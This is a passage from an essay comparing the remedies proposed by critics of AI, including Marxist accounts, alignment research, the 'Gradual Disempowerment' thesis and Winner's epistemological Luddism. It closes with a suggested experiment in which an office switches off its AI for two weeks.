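Each account recommends a different remedy, and some of these remedies do little about the dangers the other accounts describe. Azaïs wants people to stop treating technology as sacred, but admits that what this would involve remains to be worked out. A modest version would be to ask what an AI system is for, how often it goes wrong and whether the office needs it, as one would with a photocopier. Heystee calls for urgency about the present but thinks our ability to limit or direct technical development will be marginal at best, so it is unclear what the urgency could achieve.

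Marxists are clearer about what to change. Pasquinelli puts politics before technology and wants to change the organisation of work on which AI is built. In practice this could mean unions that bargain over AI, as the screenwriters did, or public ownership of the companies. Public ownership could redirect the profits, which would matter greatly in the world that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, because everyone would have an income from the machines. But it would not make a model obey, and a publicly owned laboratory could connect a test to the internet by mistake as easily as a private one.

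Alignment research has the opposite limitation. If it succeeds, models will do what their operators want, and the gains will go to whoever the operators are. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop gradual human disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They recommend ways of measuring and protecting human influence over institutions.

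Winner's epistemological Luddism is more modest, but an organisation could try it now. An insurance office could turn off its AI for two weeks and record which jobs the staff could no longer do, which they did more slowly and which nobody missed. The office would learn how far it could still refuse the next version. But the experiment will become harder to run each year, as the people who remember how to do the work without AI retire.
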